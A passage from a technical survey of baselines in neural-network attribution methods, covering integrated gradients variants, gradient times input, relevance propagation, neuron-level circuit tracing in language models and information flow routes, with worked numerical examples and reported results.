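*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) applies a similar idea to classifiers. Its neutral prediction gives every class the same probability, so with 1,000 classes each gets 0.001. The method starts from the actual image and changes it in small steps that move the prediction towards this uniform one. It then adds up the effects of these changes on the logit of the class it is explaining.

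The steps are meant to follow the shortest route between the two predictions under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Because the probabilities in each prediction add up to 1, taking their square roots gives a point on a sphere of radius 1. The shortest route is the arc between the two points, and squaring the values along it turns them back into probabilities. Halfway from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), for example, the prediction is about (0.72, 0.28). At each step, the algorithm searches for a small, smooth change to the image that brings the network's prediction close to the next point on the arc.

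The method generates its own baseline, the image at the end of the path, so the user doesn't supply one. Apart from numerical error, the attributions add up to the logit on the actual image minus the logit on this final image. Martino and Tschiatschek state this clearly, and they separately measure how far the final prediction is from uniform, because the algorithm can stop short of its target. Many images could give a uniform prediction, and which one the algorithm approaches depends partly on its step limits and smoothness settings.

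Even an exactly uniform prediction would not determine the total to be divided. With two classes, the logits (0, 0) and (5, 5) both give probabilities of 0.5. If the logit being explained is 8 on the actual image, the total is 8 in the first case and 3 in the second. Hentschel avoids this ambiguity by subtracting the average logit from each logit before computing attributions.

"Neutral" also has more than one reasonable definition. For classifiers, Hentschel uses the average class probabilities instead of equal ones. Suppose a network detects a disease in 1% of scans on average, and gives one patient a probability of 20%. We have to explain a fall of 30 percentage points if the baseline is a uniform prediction of 50%, but a rise of 19 points if it is the average prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek also allow other references, such as a prediction that favours a particular rival class.

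Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe on six image classifiers against ten existing methods. On five of the six, it had the highest score on a version of the insertion test that checks whether confidence rises in proportion to the attributions. With ResNet18, it scored 0.597 and IG scored 0.443. On the ordinary insertion test, Blur IG scored 0.563 and FRInGe scored 0.492. They point out that the test also blurred the missing pixels, which may have favoured Blur IG.

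### A healthy version of the same scan

A baseline of zeros can hide the evidence for a medical diagnosis when a zero is itself a symptom, as with the blood sugar level of 0 in the previous section. For example, manometry measures the pressure in a patient's oesophagus during swallowing, and several swallowing disorders consist of weak or missing pressure.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) instead generate a clinically normal version of each patient's data and use it as the baseline for IG. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They adjust the patient's code until the classifier classifies the reconstructed image as normal with high confidence. In a second version, they average over 50 generated normal images.

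One objection to ordinary expected gradients is that its paths turn one patient's scan into another's, passing through anatomically unrealistic images. A normal version of the same scan should differ from the original mainly where the disease is.

The study's evaluation samples were 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung and 277 brain MRI scans showing tumours. Geiger and colleagues compared each attribution map with a mask of the diseased region. The scores below give the probability that a random pixel inside the mask ranks above a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

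| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Uniform noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Training samples (EG) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| One generated normal image | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 generated normal images | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The generated baselines helped most with manometry, where missing pressure is often the symptom. They reduced the share of attribution that fell outside the mask from 0.85 with zeros to 0.73 with one generated image. The advantage was small or absent on the other two datasets. An all-white baseline scored highest on the chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung can appear as a dark region. Most of the tumours were bright, and a black baseline did nearly as well on them as the generated ones. A user who knows how the disease looks could therefore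 often pick a suitable plain colour. Geiger and colleagues also found that the autoencoder sometimes produced unrealistic images, especially for the chest X-rays.

As with the pointing game, a high score doesn't prove that the map is accurate. Suppose the classifier relies on a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. If the generated image keeps the label, the label gets no attribution, because it is the same in both images. The map would look medically sensible but miss the classifier's reliance on the label. The generator might also remove the label, since the classifier guides its changes, but the user would have to look at the baseline to know whether it did.

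### Matching the baseline to the question

The loan and medical examples suggest that there may be no single best baseline. In *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), Mamalakis and colleagues make this argument for geoscience, where networks often predict a quantity such as temperature. They report that attributions depend strongly on the baseline and that applications in the field had tended to overlook this. They consider the average input one of the choices that are especially informative to scientists.

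Suppose a model estimates the global temperature anomaly by averaging the anomalies of two equally large regions. This year the regions are 3° and 1° above the pre-industrial level, so the estimate is 2°.

| Question | Baseline | Share of region A | Share of region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is it warmer than in pre-industrial times? | (0°, 0°) | 1.5° | 0.5° |
| Why is it warmer than the recent average? | (1°, 1°) | 1° | 0° |

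Both rows are sensible scientific comparisons. Region B contributed to the warming since pre-industrial times, but not to the difference between this year and the recent average. If a map of the second row didn't state its baseline, readers could wrongly conclude that region B never warmed.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested this idea on the Lorenz-63 model, a chaotic system of three known equations. They trained a network to forecast the system and calculated from the equations what different kinds of explanation should look like. They separated methods with a user-chosen baseline from those with a built-in one, and concluded that the families suit different questions. They also found that the network's explanations could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best, so accurate predictions are not evidence that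 an explanation is physically realistic.

If the question determines the baseline, authors should report both. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use additive attributions. It covers the assumptions behind the numbers, which they group into five choices:

| Choice | What authors need to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Its value comes from a random training sample |
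| Reference | What they compare the input with | A black image |
| Path | How they get from the reference to the input | A straight line |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | Copies of the image with random patches hidden |
| Conservation rule | Which quantity they pass back through the network | A score whose total stays the same in every layer |

Two studies that use the same dataset can still get different attributions if their value functions, which define the model's output when features are missing, differ. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, adds features one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model is f = x₁. We explain the input (1, 1). If a missing x₁ takes a random value regardless of x₂, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.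 If we instead infer the missing x₁ from x₂, knowing x₂ = 1 is enough to predict the output, and each feature gets 0.5. Because the model never uses x₂, only the first result describes what the model computes, while the second describes how much each feature helps predict the output in this dataset.

### What complete attributions cannot tell us

Even a fully reported attribution may not support the conclusion a user wants to draw. People often read a positive attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output, or a zero attribution as a sign that changing it would have no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither inference is reliable in general. It mentions a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took attributions near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect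 on patient survival.

The following three models all output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1:

| Model | Attribution of x | Effect of slightly increasing x at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | The output rises |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | The output falls |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | The output stays the same |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in every row, since x is the only input and the output rises by 1. The attribution correctly describes the difference between the two endpoints but contains no information about the slope at x = 1.

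The theorem extends this to models with many features, for attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. Completeness has its usual meaning, except that if there are several references, the baseline output is the average output over them. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG, EG and SHAP have both properties.

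There are two further conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the baseline's weight must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour within that range with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks satisfy this second condition.

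Suppose a user decides from the attributions alone whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let p be the user's lowest probability of answering "rises" across all models where that is correct, and q the lowest probability of answering "falls" across all models where that is correct. By the theorem, p + q can't exceed 1, whatever rule the user follows. The user can reach 1 without the attributions, by flipping a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or always answering "falls" (0 + 1). The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviours, such as changing and staying constant.

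Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. This is misleading because IG satisfies both properties that the theorem assumes. The theorem instead limits what users can infer from the results.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, so a rule could fail its standard and still work for most networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to infer whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was demanding because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, and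 changing a single pixel usually has little effect.

The theorem assumes a baseline chosen independently of the model, so it doesn't directly cover FRInGe, CIG or the generated medical images, whose baselines depend on the model's predictions. Such methods can still have the same problem. CIG, for instance, also gives an attribution of 1 in all three rows of the table if the neutral output is 0 and x = 0 is the only neutral data point.

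Several kinds of inference remain possible. Attributions are reliable when the model is linear, and the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. Users can also rule out misleading cases using other knowledge about the model or its training, or they can change the feature and run the model again. For a set of 10 features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether changing the features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. The guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, and the user must specify which features to change and by how much.

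## Gradient times input and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients at least has a setting where a user can enter a baseline. *Gradient times input* has none. It multiplies each input by the slope of the output at the actual input:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The formula uses only the input x, and evaluating it takes one backward pass. The baseline appears when we work out the sum of the attributions.

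### The tangent plane

The tangent plane touches f at x and has the same slopes there. Its height at any other point u is

T(u) = f(x) + Σᵢ (uᵢ − xᵢ) × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

At u = 0 this becomes T(0) = f(x) − Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ. The sum on the right is the sum of the attributions, so

Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − T(0)

Gradient times input therefore satisfies completeness with a zero baseline for the plane, but not for the network. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves an equivalent result, and *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026) describes the method as IG with an all-zero baseline and a single step.

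For the earlier neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), both slopes are 1, so gradient times input gives attributions of 1 and 1. They sum to 2, although the output is 1. This is because the tangent plane, u₁ + u₂ − 1, equals −1 at zero, and the attributions account for the difference between 1 and −1, even though a ReLU can never output −1. IG with the same zero baseline gives 0.5 and 0.5 because it takes the flat part of the function into account.

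The plane can also fail to reflect an actual change in the function's output. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the plane is flat at x = 2, so slope times distance gave x no credit in the earlier example.

The plane and the network do agree at zero if the network uses only ReLUs and has no biases (constants that neurons add to their weighted sums). Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the output follows a straight line from zero to x. Gradient times input then gives the same attributions as IG with a zero baseline. The two-pixel detector ReLU(b − a) is an example. For a black object on a white background, gradient times input gives 0 to the object and 1 to the background, as IG does with a black baseline, so it has the same problem with black pixels even though it has no baseline setting.

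### Crediting the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, account for the gap by giving the biases attributions too. They prove that for any ReLU network,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

where bⱼ are the biases. The second sum is T(0). In the neuron above, the bias of −1 has a slope of 1, so it gets −1, and the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

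Srinivas and Fleuret argue that crediting the biases avoids having to choose a baseline, but their method still has a hidden one. Their proof treats each bias as an extra input, and multiplying a bias by its gradient compares it with a bias of zero. The hidden baseline is therefore a network with no biases and an input of zeros, which outputs 0. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the method gives all the credit to the leading 1 and none to x. This is a fair description of the function near x = 2, where the output doesn't depend on x.

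This differs from running the actual network on zeros. Sarpong and Commey point out that the full gradients add up to f(x), not to the change in output from a baseline. Subtracting the bias part doesn't recover that change either. In the example neuron, the bias part is −1, but the neuron outputs 0 at (0, 0).

A linear model with D inputs has D weights and a bias, so D numbers can't fully describe it. From this, Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a map with one number per input can't both stay constant wherever the network is linear and contain enough information to recover the output. They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive because the output is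 three times as sensitive to x₁ at both points. But IG also counts the part of the path below 1, where x₂ has the larger weight, and that part is a larger share of the shorter path.

For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret turn the full gradients into a picture called *FullGrad*. They take absolute values, rescale the map for each layer, enlarge it to the size of the image and add the maps together. After these steps, the picture's values no longer sum to the network's output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the implementation also drops the biases of the fully connected layer, so completeness holds in theory but not for the resulting pictures.

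### The constant-shift test

The model f = 2x outputs 2 at x = 1, and gradient times input gives x an attribution of 2. Suppose we add 3 to every input and give the model a bias of −6 to compensate. The input is now 4, and the output is still 2 × 4 − 6 = 2. The slope is still 2, but the attribution is now 2 × 4 = 8.

The two models give the same output in every case. The only change is that a stored value of 0 now represents x = −3. The attribution of 8 is correct for comparing x = 1 with x = −3, but that comparison is a result of how x is stored, not a deliberate choice.

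Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this idea to test attribution methods. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, adjusting only the first layer's biases to cancel the change. The two networks have the same weights and make the same predictions. A method passes if it gives the same attributions for both. In a further test, they added a checkered pattern to the images instead of a constant.

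| Method | Subtracting 1 from every pixel | Adding a checkered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Fails | Fails |
| IG, baseline of zeros | Fails | Fails |
| IG, black baseline | Passes | Fails |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Fails | Fails |
| PatternAttribution | Passes | Passes |

Plain gradients, Guided Backprop and PatternNet passed the test with a uniform shift. The last two look for input patterns that excite a neuron. All three depend on the network's weights or learned patterns and don't multiply by the input. PatternAttribution uses a reference point, but it estimates this point from how the data vary, so the reference shifts with the data.

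IG with a black baseline passes the uniform test because Kindermans and colleagues define black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which falls from 0 to −1 when every pixel is shifted by −1. A checkered pattern changes some pixels more than others, so a uniform image no longer corresponds to the original black one. IG then fails because the baseline doesn't change with the data. A user could fix this by adding the pattern to the baseline too, but gradient times input has no baseline for the user to adjust.

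Someone could exploit this weakness to produce a misleading explanation. Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat and calculated a shift that would make it appear in the attributions for a digit. In the model f = 2x at x = 1, adding 49 to the stored input and setting the bias to −98 gives an attribution of 100. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data as a partial remedy. Subtracting the average image, for example, removes any added constant and makes the average image the hidden baseline.

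### Passing relevance backwards

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output, which it calls relevance, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. If input i has the value aᵢ and the weight wᵢⱼ, and neuron j has the weighted sum zⱼ and relevance Rⱼ, then

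Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ × wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

If the neuron 3a + b has a relevance of 18 at a = 2 and b = 3, it passes 12 to a and 6 to b. A common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

In ReLU networks this procedure gives the same result as gradient times input. Suppose each neuron's relevance equals its weighted sum times its gradient, Rⱼ = zⱼ × gⱼ. Substituting this into the formula cancels zⱼ and leaves Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × gⱼ. The sum is the gradient for input i, so the relation also holds one layer down. An active ReLU passes on both relevance and gradient unchanged, and an inactive one passes on neither. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this for linear layers, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows the equivalence for networks with piecewise linear activation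 functions.

The equivalence is exact only as ε approaches zero, and only if the denominator includes the bias. In ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), each input contributes 1 and the bias contributes −1, so the sum is 1 and each input receives a relevance of 1. Without the bias in the denominator, each input would receive 0.5. The equivalence doesn't cover LRP's other rules, such as one that gives more weight to positive contributions.

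For smooth activation functions, ε-LRP uses the ratio of a neuron's output to its weighted sum, f(z)/z, while gradient times input uses the slope at z. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that for tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through zero, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. ε-LRP therefore in effect compares each neuron's weighted sum with zero. DeepLIFT compares each neuron with its value on a baseline input. The paper proves that the two methods match if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and every activation function is 0 at 0. The sigmoid function does not meet the last condition because its value at 0 is 0.5. At z = 0.01 its ratio is about 50, although its slope is never above 0.25, so ε-LRP can give a few inputs very large attributions.

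### Relevance inside language models

Transformers multiply activations by one another, which makes the credit add up to too much. The product of 2 and 3 is 6, but gradient times input gives 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. Researchers therefore use special rules for the nonlinear parts:

| Part of the model | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Freeze the divisor | Divide by 5 even if the vector's length changes |
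| SiLU, the function z × σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid | Freeze σ(z) | At z = 1, use 0.73 instead of the slope 0.93 |
| Attention | Freeze the attention pattern | Keep a weight of 0.5 whatever the words |
| Product of two activations | Halve the gradient | Give 3 to each factor of 2 × 3 |

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) use rules of this kind to improve attribution patching. They multiply the difference between a component's activations on two prompts by an LRP coefficient instead of a gradient, so their method still needs a second prompt. They tested both methods on 100 pairs of prompts like Nanda's example with John and Mary. The table below shows how closely each method's estimates correlated with the results of activation patching, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Each cell gives attribution patching on the left and RelP on the right.

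| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models, and RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, the exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The weakest results were for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, which is a concern for using the method on larger models. They didn't freeze the attention pattern in these experiments, so the high correlations are not evidence that freezing it is harmless.

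### Dropping the second prompt

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply RelP to single neurons and freeze attention. They look for *circuits*, small sets of components that are enough to produce a behaviour. Their main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts similar to Mueller's "The manager".

To score a circuit, the researchers replace every neuron outside it with its average activation and measure the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's performance that remains. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 1 with every neuron averaged and 3.7 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (3.7 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.9. With pairs of prompts, RelP found circuits of about 200 neurons with almost perfect faithfulness. The researchers credit this partly to their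 choice of unit. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the feed-forward layers' outputs, which earlier studies had used to represent neurons.

They then repeated the experiment with "a zero baseline" instead of the second prompt, so a neuron's attribution is its activation times its gradient. RelP again needed fewer neurons than IG to reach a given faithfulness. This held whether they replaced the other neurons with averages or with zeros, so the result doesn't depend on using the same baseline for the attribution and the test. The experiment still includes a contrast because the score compares the correct verb with the wrong one.

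Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a benchmark for finding circuits made of larger components, this time with pairs of prompts. Its average error was 0.08, the same as that of a version of attribution patching, though they call RelP the best-performing method there. The same kind of patching had an error of 0.15 when it used average activations instead of those from a second prompt. On this benchmark, changing the baseline made more difference than replacing the gradient with RelP.

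For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the researchers traced each prompt separately and attributed the sum of the five highest logits. They did not compare this sum with the logits of other outputs, so a neuron that raises every logit equally could get a large attribution without affecting the prediction. Interventions help to rule out such cases. The researchers found 257 neurons with high attributions for the Dallas prompt, selected 23 and sorted them by hand into six groups. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

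### Conservation and the zero baseline

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate this process. Their software traces the neurons, groups those with similar roles into clusters and uses language models to describe each cluster. It relies on an identity for the residual stream at any one layer. If hᵈ are the numbers in the stream at all positions, and M(h) is the logit of one token in the version of the model with frozen parts and halved gradients, then

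Σᵈ hᵈ × ∂M/∂hᵈ = M(h)

The paper calls this property conservation, and its formula contains no baseline. Conservation is nevertheless equivalent to completeness with a baseline of zero, which requires the attributions to sum to M(h) − M(0), because M(0) = 0. Once the attention pattern, the divisors and the σ factors are frozen, the equations only multiply and add activations, with no biases, so a stream of zeros produces zeros in every later layer and in the logits. In a model with biases, the attributions would leave a remainder, as they did for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

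If the logit for "Austin" is 20, the attributions explain why it is 20 rather than 0. The comparison is with a state in which every logit is 0 and all tokens are equally probable, which no ordinary prompt produces. The identity applies to one layer at a time. Adding up attributions across layers would count the same credit more than once, because earlier neurons act partly through later ones.

The zero baseline also gives credit to parts of the input that every prompt shares. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found that most of a neuron's input attribution goes to the special marker at the start of the text, which they exclude by hand. If the baseline were a second prompt, the marker would automatically get exactly zero attribution because it is the same in both prompts.

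They tested the clusters by changing their activations. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a cluster associated with naming capitals made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. But only three of the 25 removals brought "Austin" below 90%, so many neurons that passed the attribution threshold made little difference to the answer, at least when the rest of the model could compensate.

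A second experiment used a prompt that sometimes leads the model to recommend taking several leftover pills at once. Another language model classified 28% of the 50 responses generated without intervention as harmful advice. The researchers also measured how each cluster's attribution correlated with the rate of harmful advice across about 150 variations of the prompt.

| Cluster | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful advice with cluster set to zero | Harmful advice with cluster doubled |
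|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The two clusters with the strongest correlations behaved as expected. The clusters for medication reminders and safety deflection had negative correlations, which suggest that they restrain harmful advice, but removing either one eliminated that advice. Arora and colleagues suspect that the reminders cluster is needed for following instructions in general. A correlation over many prompts can reflect differences in wording, so we can't infer from it what changing a cluster would do on one prompt.

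## Information flow routes and the case against contrasting prompts

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) makes the clearest argument for doing without a second prompt. It argues that activation patching requires people to write prompt pairs by hand, so researchers can study only the predictions that fit a template. The results also depend on which contrasting prompt the researcher picks. Patching needs a separate run for every component or connection, and later components can compensate for a patch and hide its effect. The paper's own method runs the model once, on one prompt, and works backwards from the output.

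### Tracing by proximity

The method treats the model's computation as a graph. Each node is the residual stream at one token position, either after an attention layer or after the feed-forward layer that follows it. The edges into a node are the vectors that add up to it, which are the previous contents of the stream and the layer's output. By holding the attention weights fixed, the method splits an attention layer's output further into one vector for each head and each position the head reads from. It keeps a feed-forward layer's output as a single vector.

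The search starts from the final residual stream at the position where the model predicts the next word:

1. List the vectors that add up to the current node.
2. Give each vector an importance between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04.
4. Repeat for the nodes that those edges come from, until the search reaches the input.

The remaining edges are the *information flow routes*. If the node y is the sum of the vectors z₁ to zₘ, the importance of each vector is

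proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

The double bars stand for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, ‖(2, −1)‖ = 3.

The formula uses no second input, but it does use the zero vector as a baseline. ‖y‖ is the distance from the zero vector to the sum y, and ‖zⱼ − y‖ is the distance from the contribution zⱼ to y. Proximity therefore measures how much closer zⱼ is to y than the zero vector is, and a contribution that is no closer gets no importance.

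Take z₁ = (3, 0) and z₂ = (−1, 1), which add up to y = (2, 1):

| Vector | Distance to (2, 1) | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector (0, 0) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 | – |
| z₁ = (3, 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| z₂ = (−1, 1) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 | 0 |

Here z₁ receives all the importance, although z₂ supplied the whole second coordinate. Matching the sum in that coordinate brings z₂ one unit closer to the sum than the zero vector is, but its −1 in the first coordinate takes it one unit further away. The search would therefore drop z₂ and not look for its causes. If the next layer reads only the second coordinate, z₂ is the only contribution that matters to it.

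The importance formula can also fail when large contributions mostly cancel. For example, contributions of 5 and −3 add up to 2, but both are further from 2 than zero is. Both proximities are therefore 0, so the formula divides zero by zero.

The formula also contains no logit, so the routes explain how the model computed the final vector but not why it scored one word higher than another. On a given prompt, the routes are the same for "Mary" and "John".

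### Names and years

Ferrando and Voita tested the method on GPT-2 Small with two tasks for which other researchers had found circuits by patching. One was *indirect object identification*, the task in Nanda's example, where the model has to name the person who receives an item. The usual contrasting prompt has three names and repeats none of them.

Ferrando and Voita measured the share of prompts on which each attention head appeared in the routes. Most of the heads in the routes belonged to the known circuit, but several others appeared on almost every prompt. These extra heads were just as active on the three-name sentences, so they disappeared when Ferrando and Voita took the difference between the two sets of frequencies. The comparison also showed that some heads in the known circuit, which carry information from the previous token, are important for both kinds of sentence and so aren't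 specific to the task.

The other task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. The contrasting prompt changes the start year's last two digits to 01. A component that normally favours years after 1732 then favours years after 1701, including years such as 1715 that are wrong for the original prompt.

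Hanna and colleagues found a circuit in which attention heads pass on the start year and feed-forward layers raise the probability of later years. They scored the model by the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones. The model scored 81.7% when intact, 72.7% when everything outside the circuit received the 01 prompts, and −36.6% when the circuit received them instead.

Ferrando and Voita compared the routes for the original prompts with those for two kinds of contrasting prompts. With start years ending in 01, all the heads that were important for the original prompts were also important for the contrast. They argue that choosing a year after 1701 still requires greater-than reasoning, because 00 would not fit. With start years ending in 00, the "greater-than heads" became less important for the contrast, so the comparison singled them out. They conclude that patching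 is fragile and its results are subjective.

Ferrando and Voita's experiment is weaker evidence about patching than they suggest, because they compared how often heads appeared in the routes and did not patch anything. Suppose a head copies the start year, so that it outputs 32 on the original prompt and 1 on the contrast. The head is in the routes for both prompts, so the comparison removes it. Patching replaces 32 with 1, which changes the model's answer and reveals the head. The 01 prompts can therefore be a good contrast for patching even if they are a poor one for comparing routes. For the same reason, the result doesn't contradict Hanna and colleagues, although Ferrando and Voita write that it does.

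Tokenization is a separate problem for the 00 contrast. GPT-2's tokenizer normally keeps "1700" as a single token but splits "1732" into "17" and "32", so Hanna and colleagues excluded years like 1700 from their data. If the contrasting prompts contained "1700" as one token, they had no separate token for the last two digits. Heads that attend to that token would then be less active, whether or not the model was comparing numbers.

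Still, the choice of contrast deserves more attention than it usually gets. *APP* (2025), which presents a faster form of patching, takes its greater-than prompts from the original dataset and contrasts them with years ending in 01. For indirect object identification, it generates the three-name contrast with code from a tutorial. Anyone who reuses a dataset this way also reuses its contrast, which can become a hidden baseline even though the method explicitly requires a contrast.

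Ferrando and Voita compare the speed of their method with that of ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by patching one connection at a time. ACDC takes 8 minutes on one graphics processor for 50 indirect-object prompts, while their method takes 5 seconds, about 100 times faster. This is an argument against exact patching more than against contrasting prompts, because attribution patching also uses a second prompt but needs only a few passes through the model.

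### What a contrast removes

A contrast removes whatever both prompts share, which can include components the model needs for the answer. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied how a small Qwen2 model completes sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" in English and Chinese. They could contrast the past tense with the present in English, but they couldn't write a matching pair in Chinese because its verbs don't change form for the past tense.

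In English, patching identified two heads that promote past-tense words in general. It did not show how the model chose the right verb, because both prompts contained the same verb. Zhang and colleagues found the heads responsible by measuring how strongly each head's output promoted the verbs in the dataset. They called them copy heads and compared the effects of ablating each group:

| Ablated heads | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
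|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads | Correct verbs keep roughly the same rank, and the competing present-tense verbs rise by 83 places | Correct verbs rise by 5 places |
| Copy heads | Past-tense verbs fall by 142 places and present-tense verbs by 221 | Verbs fall by 202 places |

The ranks are positions in the model's list of likely next tokens, averaged over the verbs. Patching with the tense contrast found the heads that separate "walked" from "walk" but missed those that make either word likely.

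Tracing without contrasts also lets researchers find patterns they did not already suspect, and so would have struggled to write contrasting prompts for. Ferrando and Voita traced a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary sentences. They found that heads that carry information from the previous token and heads that join the pieces of a split word were among the most important in their layers. They also found that the first full stop in a text often takes over the role of the marker at the start of the text, even in an abbreviation such as "St." The residual stream at that full stop passes through most layers almost unchanged.

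The drawback is that the routes mix components needed for almost every prompt with task-specific ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the method tends to find larger circuits with more generic components than patching does. They measured how often each head appeared in the routes of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. The frequencies for English and Chinese indirect-object prompts correlated at 0.72. The correlation between the English indirect-object prompts and the unrelated past-tense task was still 0.48, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that generic heads account for some of the overlap.

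Ferrando and Voita isolate the task-specific part of the routes by comparing them with the routes for a contrasting prompt. Their indirect-object experiment shows that this works, but the comparison requires choosing a contrasting prompt, which the method was meant to avoid.

### The ablation as part of the task

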